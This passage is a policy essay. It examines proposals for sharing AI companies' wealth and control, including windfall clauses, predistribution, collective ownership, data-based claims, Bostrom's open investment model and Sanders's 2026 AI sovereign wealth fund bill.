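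O'Keefe and colleagues note that a minority stake would avoid the *Revlon* problem, so a company could apparently give the distributor 20 percent of the votes without running into it. Non-voting shares are simpler, and their holders would have some protection because directors would owe them legal duties as shareholders. But the holders could not choose the directors or tell the company what to build.

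Money can still shift power indirectly. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments would find it easier to regulate an AI monopoly that had given away part of its wealth, and that organizations funded by the windfall could counter the monopoly's lobbying. This could matter a great deal if the payments were large, but it could have no effect before they started.

### Would the sharing start too late?

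In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning criticize windfall clauses mainly for taking effect too late. Huang co-founded the project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, and Manning studies AI's effects on workers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A windfall clause takes effect only after one company has captured an extraordinary share of the world's income. By then its owners could use their wealth to shape laws, and perhaps to overturn or ignore the clause. Huang and Manning would rather spread ownership and opportunity beforehand to prevent such extreme inequality.

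The idea draws on the work of the American philosopher John Rawls, who contrasted two kinds of market economy. Under welfare-state capitalism, a small class can own most of the productive wealth, and the government helps people whose incomes are too low. Under a property-owning democracy, laws and public institutions spread capital and education widely from the start, so that a small group can't control the economy and, through it, politics. Huang and Manning quote the political theorists Martin O'Neill and Thad Williamson, who describe Rawls's ideal as predistributive. In their account, it gives every citizen the means to take part in economic life as an independent equal whom nobody dominates.

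The windfall clause is closer to welfare-state capitalism, because it redistributes income after a few people own most of the capital. Altman's equity fund is closer to a property-owning democracy, but only if most people keep their shares.

To illustrate their argument, Huang and Manning mistakenly write that a company with profits of 10 percent of gross world product would donate about 1.81 percent of those profits. It would owe 1.809 percent of *gross world product*, or about 18 percent of its profits. If gross world product were $120 trillion, the company would earn $12 trillion and owe about $2.2 trillion, not $217 billion. Their summary of the rates also leaves out the 20 percent bracket, which accounts for nearly all of this payment.

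The argument about timing still holds after the correction. The company would keep about 82 percent of its profits, or $9.8 trillion a year before tax. Huang and Manning's "less than 2%" is accurate for a company that has only just reached a windfall. With profits of 1 percent of gross world product, or $1.2 trillion in this example, such a company would be more profitable than any in history but would owe $10.8 billion, or 0.9 percent of its profits.

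Huang and Manning also argue, less convincingly, that governments would probably break up, regulate or nationalize such a company before the clause took effect. They cite the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly that the government broke up although its revenue had peaked at only about 0.4 percent of world output. But governments that could break up an AI giant could probably also make it keep its promise. The worry that the company would ignore the clause assumes that governments would already be too weak to do either.

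Their own proposals are starting points rather than finished policies. They include:

- pooling computing power between countries
- supporting open-source AI
- making sure that new models work in more languages
- directing AI toward tools that help workers do more, instead of replacing them
- helping more people to own part of AI companies, for example by encouraging the companies to list on stock markets

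Few of these proposals would give the public a vote on what a company builds. A stock market listing mainly helps people who have savings to invest. Skills and better tools could help workers as long as employers need them, but in Restrepo's model labor's share of income would still fall toward zero. In that case, people would need to own shares or compute to keep up with economic growth.

Sharing early also costs companies more, so fewer may accept it. But O'Keefe and colleagues think companies used to sharing might resist less when their profits became enormous. Huang and Manning say predistribution can complement redistribution, which may still be necessary.

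### Furendal's case for collective ownership

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Markus Furendal (2024), a political scientist at Stockholm University, examines more direct ways to change who owns AI. Furendal uses "collective ownership" for many arrangements that would give society more control over the technology and the value it creates, from public research projects and worker cooperatives to funds that hold shares for citizens and, at the far end, nationalization.

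One of Furendal's arguments is about justice. Many welfare states depend on taxing wages, but neither unemployed workers nor the machines that replace them pay income tax. Furendal thinks taxing capital more heavily instead could work. He is less hopeful about the windfall clause, which he calls "bound to remain an empty promise" because companies such as OpenAI had already retreated from their earlier ideals.

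Furendal nevertheless sees a political advantage in ownership. Many people regard a tax as the government taking what is theirs. If companies had to put some of their profits, as shares, into a fund that citizens controlled, people would receive dividends as owners. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would then share in its profits.

This might not satisfy people who object to taxes. Requiring a company to issue shares to a public fund makes its existing owners poorer, just as a tax does. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, and they expect lawsuits claiming that the tax takes private property unconstitutionally. If a court agreed, the government would have to pay fair market value for the shares.

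Furendal's other main argument is about democracy. First, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Voters can elect governments that regulate AI companies, but they mostly react to choices that executives have already made. Furendal cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it must also be the right way to govern a business. Second, very rich companies can limit voters' choices by lobbying against laws, or by moving their investments abroad if a country raises taxes. Furendal thinks that redistributing income would leave this power in place, and that only a change in ownership would deal with it.

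The second part is the more persuasive reason to look beyond income, and Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when private power threatens democratic institutions. But a company strong enough to defeat regulation could probably also defeat an attempt to change its owners. Collective ownership would therefore have to start while governments were still stronger than the companies. Huang and Manning make the same point about timing.

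Ownership doesn't guarantee control, either. Furendal acknowledges that managers often control companies whose shares are widely spread, and that a small political elite can abuse state ownership in a country without real democracy. Who gets control also depends on the form of ownership. Worker cooperatives would give power to AI companies' employees but not to the people AI puts out of work. Nationalizing American AI companies might give Americans more control, but most people affected by AI would still have none.

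Some critics also fear that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal replies that private AI research has always relied on publicly funded science, and that a public project on the scale of the Apollo program could attract talented researchers. He adds that voters should decide how fast AI develops, and that they might well choose to go quickly. His argument for a public project has become harder to defend as costs have risen. Furendal cites an estimate that training Google's leading model in 2023 cost $190 million. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 raised more than 600 times as much, although that money pays for far more than one model.

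### Does training data give people a claim?

Furendal also makes a justice argument based on how companies built AI. They trained their models on text, pictures and music that other people made, often without asking or paying them. One answer is to pay each person individually. This could work for someone like Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose style image generators often imitated, but it would do little for most people, because one person's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing on their own. Furendal notes that most people who use services to sell their data can earn only $5 to $15 a month.

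Furendal prefers to treat the data as a "digital commons", a resource that everyone owns together. In 1797 Thomas Paine argued that people who turned land into private property owed compensation to everyone they shut out, and he proposed a grant for each person at age 21. In Furendal's version, AI companies would owe something to the whole public, including people who never wrote anything online.

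The obvious objection is that data isn't like land, because fencing a field stops others from farming it, while copying a web page leaves the page where it was. Companies also do a lot of work to turn raw text into a useful model. Furendal answers that the first companies had a chance that won't come again, because they collected the internet while human writing was plentiful and easy to get, before AI-generated text began to crowd it out. This answer depends on human data staying scarce and important. If later companies can train equally good models on AI-generated data, the first ones have taken much less from everyone else.

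Even if the claim succeeds, it doesn't follow that the public should control AI companies. Furendal himself acknowledges that a basic income or a capital grant might be enough to settle the debt.

In 2021, a few months after founding Anthropic, people at the company discussed a plan that went further than cash payments. An internal memo, made public as an exhibit in a copyright lawsuit, proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who supplied its data would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. The memo's author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age", according to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). Companies would adopt the practice voluntarily at first, and it could later become a legal right.

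The memo's author is uncertain. In March, RadicalxChange (2026), an organization that campaigns for payments for data, attributed it to Amodei. In a later essay, the organization described the author as unknown, but said that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones all wrote notes in the margins. Amodei thought that companies and creators might eventually reach such an arrangement, but only after "hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", which he hoped to avoid by proposing the arrangement at the start.

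The memo shows that Anthropic's leaders took the claim seriously, but the memo wasn't a promise. Five years later, according to RadicalxChange, no AI company had built such a system or publicly proposed one. A company that paid for all its data would be at a disadvantage against rivals that trained on the same material for free. American antitrust law also discourages creators from bargaining together for better terms. RadicalxChange wants Congress to make an exception, as it did for farm cooperatives in 1922.

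The same lawsuit did produce payments to authors. A judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could use some copyrighted books for training because its models turned them into something new, PYMNTS reported. But the ruling did not protect Anthropic's use of more than seven million titles from piracy websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per title, according to *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026). The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and the first payments should go out in late November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

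The settlement equals about a thousandth of Anthropic's value when it went public. Some authors thought it was too small for the harm they expect from AI. In its October stock market filing, Anthropic still defended its use of training data as fair use (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

However, a settlement can include ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which the people it had harmed received a 23 percent stake. For generative AI, they would prefer the government to collect shares on everyone's behalf, because companies used the whole public's conversations, faces and voices. They also want those shares to give the public a say in board decisions.

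Any such plan has to decide how much the data is worth. Although removing one person's writing would make no noticeable difference to a model, removing everyone's would make it useless. RadicalxChange describes a method by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez that would estimate the total value of the data instead of pricing every item, using scaling laws, which measure how a model improves with more data. They would then divide that value among kinds of sources according to how much of each went into training. If data accounted for 20 percent of a model's $10 billion in profits, and news articles made up 5 percent of the training data, news publishers and writers would share $100 million. The estimate would be rough, because a small amount of excellent text might contribute more than its share of the training data.

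RadicalxChange also suggests a way to transfer control of the most capable models. A company would name a price for its model and pay a percentage of that price to a public fund each year. At 5 percent, a company that named $100 billion would pay $5 billion a year. It could name $40 billion and pay only $2 billion, but it would then have to sell the model to a qualified buyer who offered $40 billion. In one version, a public trust would own the model permanently, and approved companies would compete in this way for the license to develop and run it.

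The system works best when the highest bidder is also the best user. RadicalxChange concedes that this condition may not hold for AI, because the company willing to pay most is the one that expects to make the most money from the model, possibly in ways the public would want to prevent. It therefore proposes that democratic institutions decide which uses to allow before anyone can bid.

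## Do these proposals make private ownership look inevitable?

Someone who wants the public to own AI companies could still welcome a plan to share the companies' profits as a first step. Some critics think such a plan would set back public ownership, because it would make private ownership seem natural and weaken the demand to change it.

### The argument from Marx to AI

The argument begins with Karl Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on a draft program for a German workers' party. The draft called for a "fair distribution" of what workers produce, and Marx thought putting the main stress on distribution was a mistake. Under capitalism, some people own the land and capital while most own only their ability to work. Marx thought the division of income followed automatically from this. He called it "only a consequence of the distribution of the conditions of production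 themselves". In his view, if workers owned the factories together, they would divide the income differently too.

For AI, the argument could run like this:

1. Who gets the income from AI depends mainly on who owns the models, chips and data centers.
2. Plans such as the windfall clause leave these in private hands and transfer some of the income afterward.
3. People then argue about how much the owners should give and who should get it. Private ownership starts to look like a fact instead of a choice, which is the effect Fisher described.
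4. People who receive money, or expect to, become less eager to change who owns AI.
5. The plans therefore help private owners keep AI, even if the people who designed them don't want that.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because Marx was writing about land and factories, and the recent critics who argue along these lines write mostly about OpenAI and American politicians, not longtermists or the windfall clause. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) comes closest to Marx's conclusion. It attacks even Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. In its view, Sanders, Trump and the AI companies' owners are converging on "the fusion of the capitalist state with the AI monopolies".

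Caring about the far future doesn't commit anyone to private ownership either. At least one philosopher has argued that concern for long-term welfare is a reason to make the economy less capitalist.

The first step of the argument is too strong. Marx himself described two ways to divide income under the same common ownership. At first, people would receive goods in proportion to their work, after deductions for investment, schools, health care and people unable to work. Later, they would receive goods according to their needs. So ownership alone doesn't determine distribution, and under private ownership a high tax can divide income very differently from a low one.

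Ownership may matter more for whether a distribution lasts. OpenAI's investors pressed the company to remove its profit cap before the cap had produced a windfall for the nonprofit. A critic can accept that private companies could share their income widely but doubt that they would keep doing so.

### What the windfall report says about expropriation

O'Keefe and colleagues tell companies that signing a windfall clause could reduce the risk of excessive taxes and of expropriation, in which a state takes private property with or without compensation. People who expected to benefit from a company's success might press their government to leave the company alone. If a government nationalized a company that had promised to share its profits worldwide, other countries would probably be angry.

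Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. It worried about criticism and nationalization, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent for a company trying to share an unexpected fortune, but a critic could just as well say the company was trying to buy protection.

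A defender could reply that a voluntary plan has to offer companies something, and that these passages come from a list of reasons for them to sign. That explains why expropriation comes up, but it doesn't make the prediction wrong. If signing protects a company from nationalization, it makes public ownership harder to achieve. But O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that signing might suggest to politicians that a company expects to become enormous, which could make it a main target if the state turned to nationalization. They don't estimate which effect would be larger.

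The report's remarks on public anger raise a similar problem. It says automatic payments would remove a "potential catalyst for popular political pressure for drastic responses", because people whose living standards held up would be less likely to start something destabilizing. Some drastic responses, such as the violent conflict and crime the report mentions elsewhere, would be bad for almost everyone. But this passage doesn't distinguish a riot from an election in which voters choose to nationalize AI. Someone who wants public ownership might be counting on the pressure that the payments would relieve.

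In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues consider a struggle between an angry public and a company that resists it. They call the struggle largely zero-sum, meaning that one side gains only what the other loses, and think everyone would be better off if the clause prevented it. They are right that both sides would waste money on the fight, but if the public won, it might gain control of the company, which the clause doesn't offer.

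O'Keefe and colleagues want countries to renegotiate the social contract before advanced AI arrives, while the economy is still calm, and they hope a windfall clause will give those talks a starting point. They accept that signing might give companies political cover for bad behavior, but think the clause is worth pursuing anyway, and say its success depends partly on continued pressure from governments and the public. However, that pressure would hold companies to the promise in the clause, and someone who wants public ownership needs pressure for a different promise.

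The passage that comes closest to naturalizing private ownership is about governments acquiring shares. It follows a discussion of a "Sovereign Automation Fund", a public body that would hold shares in AI companies and give everyone dividends and votes that they could not sell. O'Keefe and colleagues count it as an advantage that such a fund would give people some control over AI as well as money. Their objections are mostly practical:

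- Large stakes would be extremely expensive.
- Companies can adopt a "poison pill", a defense against takeovers that commonly stops a buyer from acquiring even 10 to 15 percent of the shares.
- At some companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the ownership structure would make it impossible to buy a meaningful stake.

A government might avoid these problems by acquiring the shares itself. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect intense opposition from people who would see this as violating "liberal international norms against expropriation", and American courts might require the government to pay compensation.

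People made those norms and could change them, yet O'Keefe and colleagues treat them as an obstacle without asking whether they are good. In their defense, O'Keefe and colleagues are predicting how others would react without endorsing that reaction. They even say that a clause paying into a fund of this kind "might ultimately be desirable".

The prediction already looks less certain than it did in 2020. Trump's second administration has bought stakes in more than twenty companies, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. The government paid for these stakes rather than expropriating them, but the purchases show that even a Republican administration can become a large shareholder.

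The charge fits the report least well on taxation. O'Keefe and colleagues call taxes a critical part of AI policy, say the clause is not meant to stop any state from taxing a windfall, and would let a suitable tax replace it. They also write that the public has heavily subsidized AI, for example by paying for basic research and engineers' education, and should get some of that investment back. This argument treats the public as having a claim on the profits, rather than relying only on the owners' generosity. Their main argument for the clause is that a company could sign it now, without waiting for governments to agree on a global tax.

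So the report presents private control as the situation companies and governments are in, and leaves open whether it should continue. It does list protecting signatories from some kinds of political change as an expected benefit of the clause.

### Bostrom's case for private ownership

Nick Bostrom, who first suggested a windfall clause, has since defended private ownership more directly. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The government of each company's home country would regulate it and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom says the present system already roughly fits this model, so anyone who favors the model should perhaps resist nationalization.

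He suggests several ways to make expropriation difficult:

- Governments could write their promises into laws and treaties.
- Companies could spread their data centers over several countries, so that no single government could seize them all.
- A group of countries could hold cryptographic keys to the data centers, which would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending a signal.
- Political and business elites could own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

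Critics worry that dividends will turn people into defenders of private ownership. Bostrom wants shares to have this effect on the powerful, because he fears that a struggle over AGI could be disastrous. Countries have long experience with property law, and he thinks it might survive the strain better than an institution invented in a hurry. Rival countries that could invest in the leading company would have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it. Today's executives and investors would also be more likely to accept the plan, which matters if AGI is only a few years away.

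Bostrom argues that private ownership could even be more equal than nationalization by one country. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it. Under private ownership, many countries could also tax their residents' dividends, which he thinks would increase private ownership's advantage in equality.

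But before those taxes, a small amount of foreign aid would close it. Suppose a nationalized American project divided a fraction *f* of its gains equally among everyone in the world and the rest equally among Americans. The Gini coefficient for the gains would be

0.958 × (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 5 percent, the result is 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range for private shares. His range describes shares in general, but AI companies are probably owned more narrowly, since founders and early investors hold large stakes in them. A project owned equally by everyone in the world would have a coefficient of 0. Bostrom agrees that such a project would be more inclusive, but doubts that the people now in power would accept it, or that it could move fast enough and keep its secrets.

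Votes could be distributed much less equally than income. Bostrom gives the example of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and suggests that founders might get some with 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

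He admits that people in poor countries could buy very few shares and would have little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, such as a secret American government project or a company that didn't sell shares to the public. Governments, charities and religious organizations could also buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people decide how to vote the shares.

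In a preface for the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom called his model "basically the status quo" and said he did not have very high conviction in it. He meant it mainly for the period before superintelligence, and thinks people should choose a fully cooperative world project if they ever get the chance.

In his paper, Bostrom proposes making private ownership hard to reverse, but he doesn't treat it as natural or inevitable. He compares it with several alternatives and gives reasons for his choice. His proposal also includes treaties and remote shutdown switches to protect private ownership, which would be unnecessary if it were inevitable.

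The promise on taxes could also conflict with Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that governments might one day write the common good principle into law. If governments had promised not to single out AI companies for punitive taxes, a company could argue that a legal duty to give up most of a windfall broke that promise. The windfall clause is more flexible here because it binds only the company and leaves governments free to tax.

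### The charge of co-optation in 2026

The argument's fourth step is the claim that a modest amount of sharing makes people less likely to demand more. Critics made this claim about OpenAI in 2026.

Sanders announced his plan for a 50 percent public stake at the start of June. Cappelletti and Kim reported that Altman then approached him privately and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not half. Trump said he liked the idea too. Soon afterward, Trump and Altman indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adopted for his bill, warn that this risks "policy co-optation". They expect officials to negotiate a voluntary deal in private, and expect it to produce either nonvoting shares or a contract to share revenue. They think the companies would get weaker regulation in return, which they describe as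 a form of bribery.

OpenAI had proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April, and Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public, according to Fortune. Altman's American Equity Fund proposal was five years old by then. This timing makes it unlikely that Altman simply copied Sanders to weaken him, but he may still have acted strategically, since a company can make an early offer to head off a larger demand that it sees coming.

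Critics can point to OpenAI's record on regulation. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's April 2026 paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety audits and incident reports and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. The April paper then proposed audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio concludes that OpenAI adopts public ideals while working against concrete steps toward them, but he also gives a more sympathetic reading, in which the company objected to the bill's details or thought a single state should not regulate AI. The comparison shows that OpenAI has supported a general idea after opposing a specific version of it, but not that the general idea reduced anyone's support for the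 specific one.

Some writers on the left instead used the wider debate to ask for more. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders's 50 percent. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) says that public ownership would not be enough without democratic control. Altman's offer plainly didn't satisfy these writers, but committed socialists are the people a modest offer is least likely to win over. The offer could affect Congress or ordinary voters quite differently.

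### Would public shareholders go easy on the companies?

Sharing AI wealth could also protect companies by giving the government and voters a reason to want high profits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public shareholding would tie the public interest to companies' profits, and prefers other ways to reach Sanders's goals. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that a fund might simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

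The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* makes the same complaint about Altman's offer, but gives two counterexamples. Britain promoted electric cars even though it collects a lot of tax from fossil fuels, and governments tax cigarettes while controlling them tightly. A government that earns money from an industry can still act against it, at least when the harm is serious and well known.

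The size of the payments should matter too. At a 5 percent yearly payout, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give each American about $6 a year, and few people would change their vote to protect that. Bearer-Friend and Polcz value the stake in Sanders's plan at $7 trillion, which would pay about $1,000 per person each year at the same payout rate. If dividends make voters protective of AI companies, Sanders's plan should have a much stronger effect than Altman's. But Sanders would also give the public seats on the companies' boards, which it could use to push directly for safer products.

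The windfall clause would probably create less loyalty among American voters than either plan. Its payments could go to people all over the world, most of whom can't vote in the countries where AI companies are based.

### Evidence from climate policy

Experiments on climate policy offer a rough analogy for the claim that small measures weaken support for large ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran six experiments with about 4,400 people, published in 2019, to test whether a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them, would reduce support for a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The nudge would require electricity companies to enroll customers in green energy plans by default but let them opt out.

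In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second, even though the second group could choose the nudge without giving up the tax.

Other experiments varied the details:

| What the researchers changed | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax, with the nudge or after it |
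|---|---|---|
| Repeated the first experiment with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Described the tax as more costly | 46% | 38% |
| Used the costly description again with new people | 45% | 26% |
| Replaced the green energy nudge with one about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Asked about one policy before the other | 61% | 43% |
| Asked graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The first two drops in the table were not statistically significant, but the other three were. The pension result suggests that people gave up on the tax only when the nudge dealt with the same problem, and were not just reluctant to choose two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

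The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent among people who saw it first and 60 percent among people who saw the nudge first. It rose back to 72 percent when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and to 73 percent when they explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge did not fall noticeably in either case.

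Similarly, Raimi (2022) writes that many researchers have found that efforts to change people's behavior on climate can reduce support for climate policy. To avoid this, Raimi recommends that campaigns be accurate about how much a behavior achieves and present it as a step toward a higher goal.

Like the nudge, a windfall clause costs little now and deals with part of a large problem, and people might overestimate its effects. If the analogy holds, the clause's supporters could reduce the danger by saying clearly that it would pay each person only about $49 a year in the windfall report's example and would not change who controls AI. O'Keefe and colleagues already say that the clause is far from sufficient on its own. People who want both sharing and public ownership might also do better to raise the idea of public ownership first.

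But the analogy has an important weakness, because the nudge appealed to people partly by letting them avoid a tax they would have to pay themselves. Most people own few shares, so taking shares from AI companies would cost them little directly and give them less reason to look for an easier answer. On the other hand, a windfall payment gives people money, which might satisfy them more than a change to their electricity plan. The experiments also measured hypothetical choices within a few minutes, while political movements last for years and can treat a small success as a reason to ask for more.

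Researchers could easily design a more direct test by telling a random half of survey respondents about a voluntary 5 percent stake, then asking all of them whether they support a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. Lower support in the half told about the 5 percent stake would be evidence for the critics' fourth step.

### How far the charge holds for each plan

Most of the plans depend on private ownership, but some only at the start. The windfall clause and OpenAI's cap could not work without private profits to share. The American Equity Fund begins with private companies, but citizens who kept all their shares could eventually own most of the stock market. A public wealth fund needs companies that issue shares, but could own any fraction of them. Universal basic compute doesn't need private owners, because a government could own the data centers and give everyone an equal share of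 the computing power.

Altman's 2021 essay and Bostrom's 2025 paper both endorse private ownership, Altman more confidently. The windfall report takes no position on who should control advanced AI.

There is much less evidence on entrenchment, because nobody has yet tried most of these plans. Bostrom's model would entrench private ownership if it worked as he intends. A national fund without voting rights might also do so to some extent, especially if its dividends became large. The equity fund could have the opposite effect, unless most people sold their shares to the rich.

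The windfall clause could strengthen private ownership or weaken it. It might calm the public and give other countries a reason to defend the company. But it would also take money the company could have spent on lobbying, and one version of the distributor, the Windfall Trust, could offer to buy the company outright. Much depends on what governments would do without the clause. If they were about to take over AI companies, a clause that persuaded them to wait would entrench private ownership. If they were going to do nothing, the clause would give people some income without displacing any government action.

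## Would a large public shareholding end private ownership of AI?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the American public own half of every large AI company, far more than the 1 to 5 percent of its shares that OpenAI has reportedly offered. On June 18, 2026, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Companies would have to hand over the shares, which would carry voting rights.

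In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders compares AI to oil and argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because companies built it on humanity's collective knowledge. He also wants the public to help decide what the companies do, because he fears that AI could one day act independently of people, with catastrophic results.

### Which companies would pay

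The levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from four kinds of business combined:

- AI data centers
- chips and other computing equipment for training or running AI
- AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train
- advanced robots for commercial or industrial use

The chipmaker Nvidia would owe shares as well as OpenAI, and so would much smaller companies. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, points out that the threshold probably applies to companies well below the industry's leaders.

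A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and would owe half of only that business. No company outside AI could own shares in the new AI company or share directors with it. Microsoft, for instance, could not keep its stake in OpenAI while also selling office software. Read literally, the rule would also stop anyone from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. Those boards had nearly the same members after the 2025 recapitalization.

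### Why half means 100 new shares

A company would have to pay the levy in newly issued shares, not existing ones. Suppose it has 100 shares. If it issued 50 more to the fund, the public would hold 50 of 150, which is only a third. The Senate bill requires the public to hold half of all shares after the payment, so the company would have to issue 100. In general, to give the public a fraction *f* of a company with N shares, it must issue

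N × *f* / (1 − *f*).

| New shares issued on 100 existing ones | Total shares | Public's part | What remains of a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 250 | 60% | 4% |

Nobody pays for the new shares, so existing shareholders lose half the value of their holdings. The last row applies to companies that try to pay too little. They would owe a penalty in further shares, raising the public's stake to at least 60 percent.

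The company would also have to give the fund matching shares in every class. Suppose a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and investors have 90 shares with one vote each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, a majority. Under the bill, the fund would get 10 ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares, giving it 190 of the new total of 380 votes. The founder's portion of the votes would fall from 53 to 26 percent. Special voting shares, which protect many technology founders from outside shareholders, would not protect them from the fund.

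Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued new shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. The public's stake would not shrink the way a stake from a single OpenAI donation would, but raising money would become more expensive for the company.

### Who would vote for the public

A new body in the Treasury Department, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. It would have seven members with five-year terms. One would represent labor and another public safety or national security. Others would need experience in AI, privacy or running a large fund. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own any part of an AI company, and could not work for one in the two years before their term or the five years after it. The president could remove them only for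 inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

The president would choose the members from lists, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the names on these lists as bipartisan. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the speaker of the House the other three. For five of the seats, these leaders would have to consult the other party's senior committee members, but would not have to follow their advice. In June 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers, so they would have written every list and made every nomination.

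With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. It could not win a vote if all the other shareholders opposed it, but many small shareholders never vote, so in practice it would usually win. It would also have to appoint as many representatives to each company's board as its shares entitled it to, which Sanders expects to be half the seats.

These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. If they thought a new model was unsafe, they could vote to delay its release. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

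### Where the $1,000 comes from

Sanders's office gets its figure of more than $1,000 a person each year from a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5 percent:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 341 million people = about $1,026 each.

The best-known AI companies would supply only a small part of this. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at the $852 billion and $1.5 trillion valuations they reached in 2026, would be worth about $1.2 trillion and pay each person about $170. Most of the money would have to come from other companies; half of Nvidia, at a $5 trillion valuation, would pay each person about $370.

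The payment would not be automatic. The bill lets Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, less running costs, and Congress could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of checks. The fund would also need cash, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that AI companies will pay normal dividends for a very long time, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). The companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover the full amount, because half would go to private shareholders.

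The fund could raise the money by selling shares, though the bill would not require this. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and about 30 percent after ten. The matching rule would not restore the stake because it applies only to newly issued shares. Until the companies pay large dividends, the public would have to give up some control to get much income from the fund.

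The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the public would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value. If share prices halved, the yearly payment would also halve, to about $513.

### The bill's prospects

Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It went to committee the same day, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no further action as of August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

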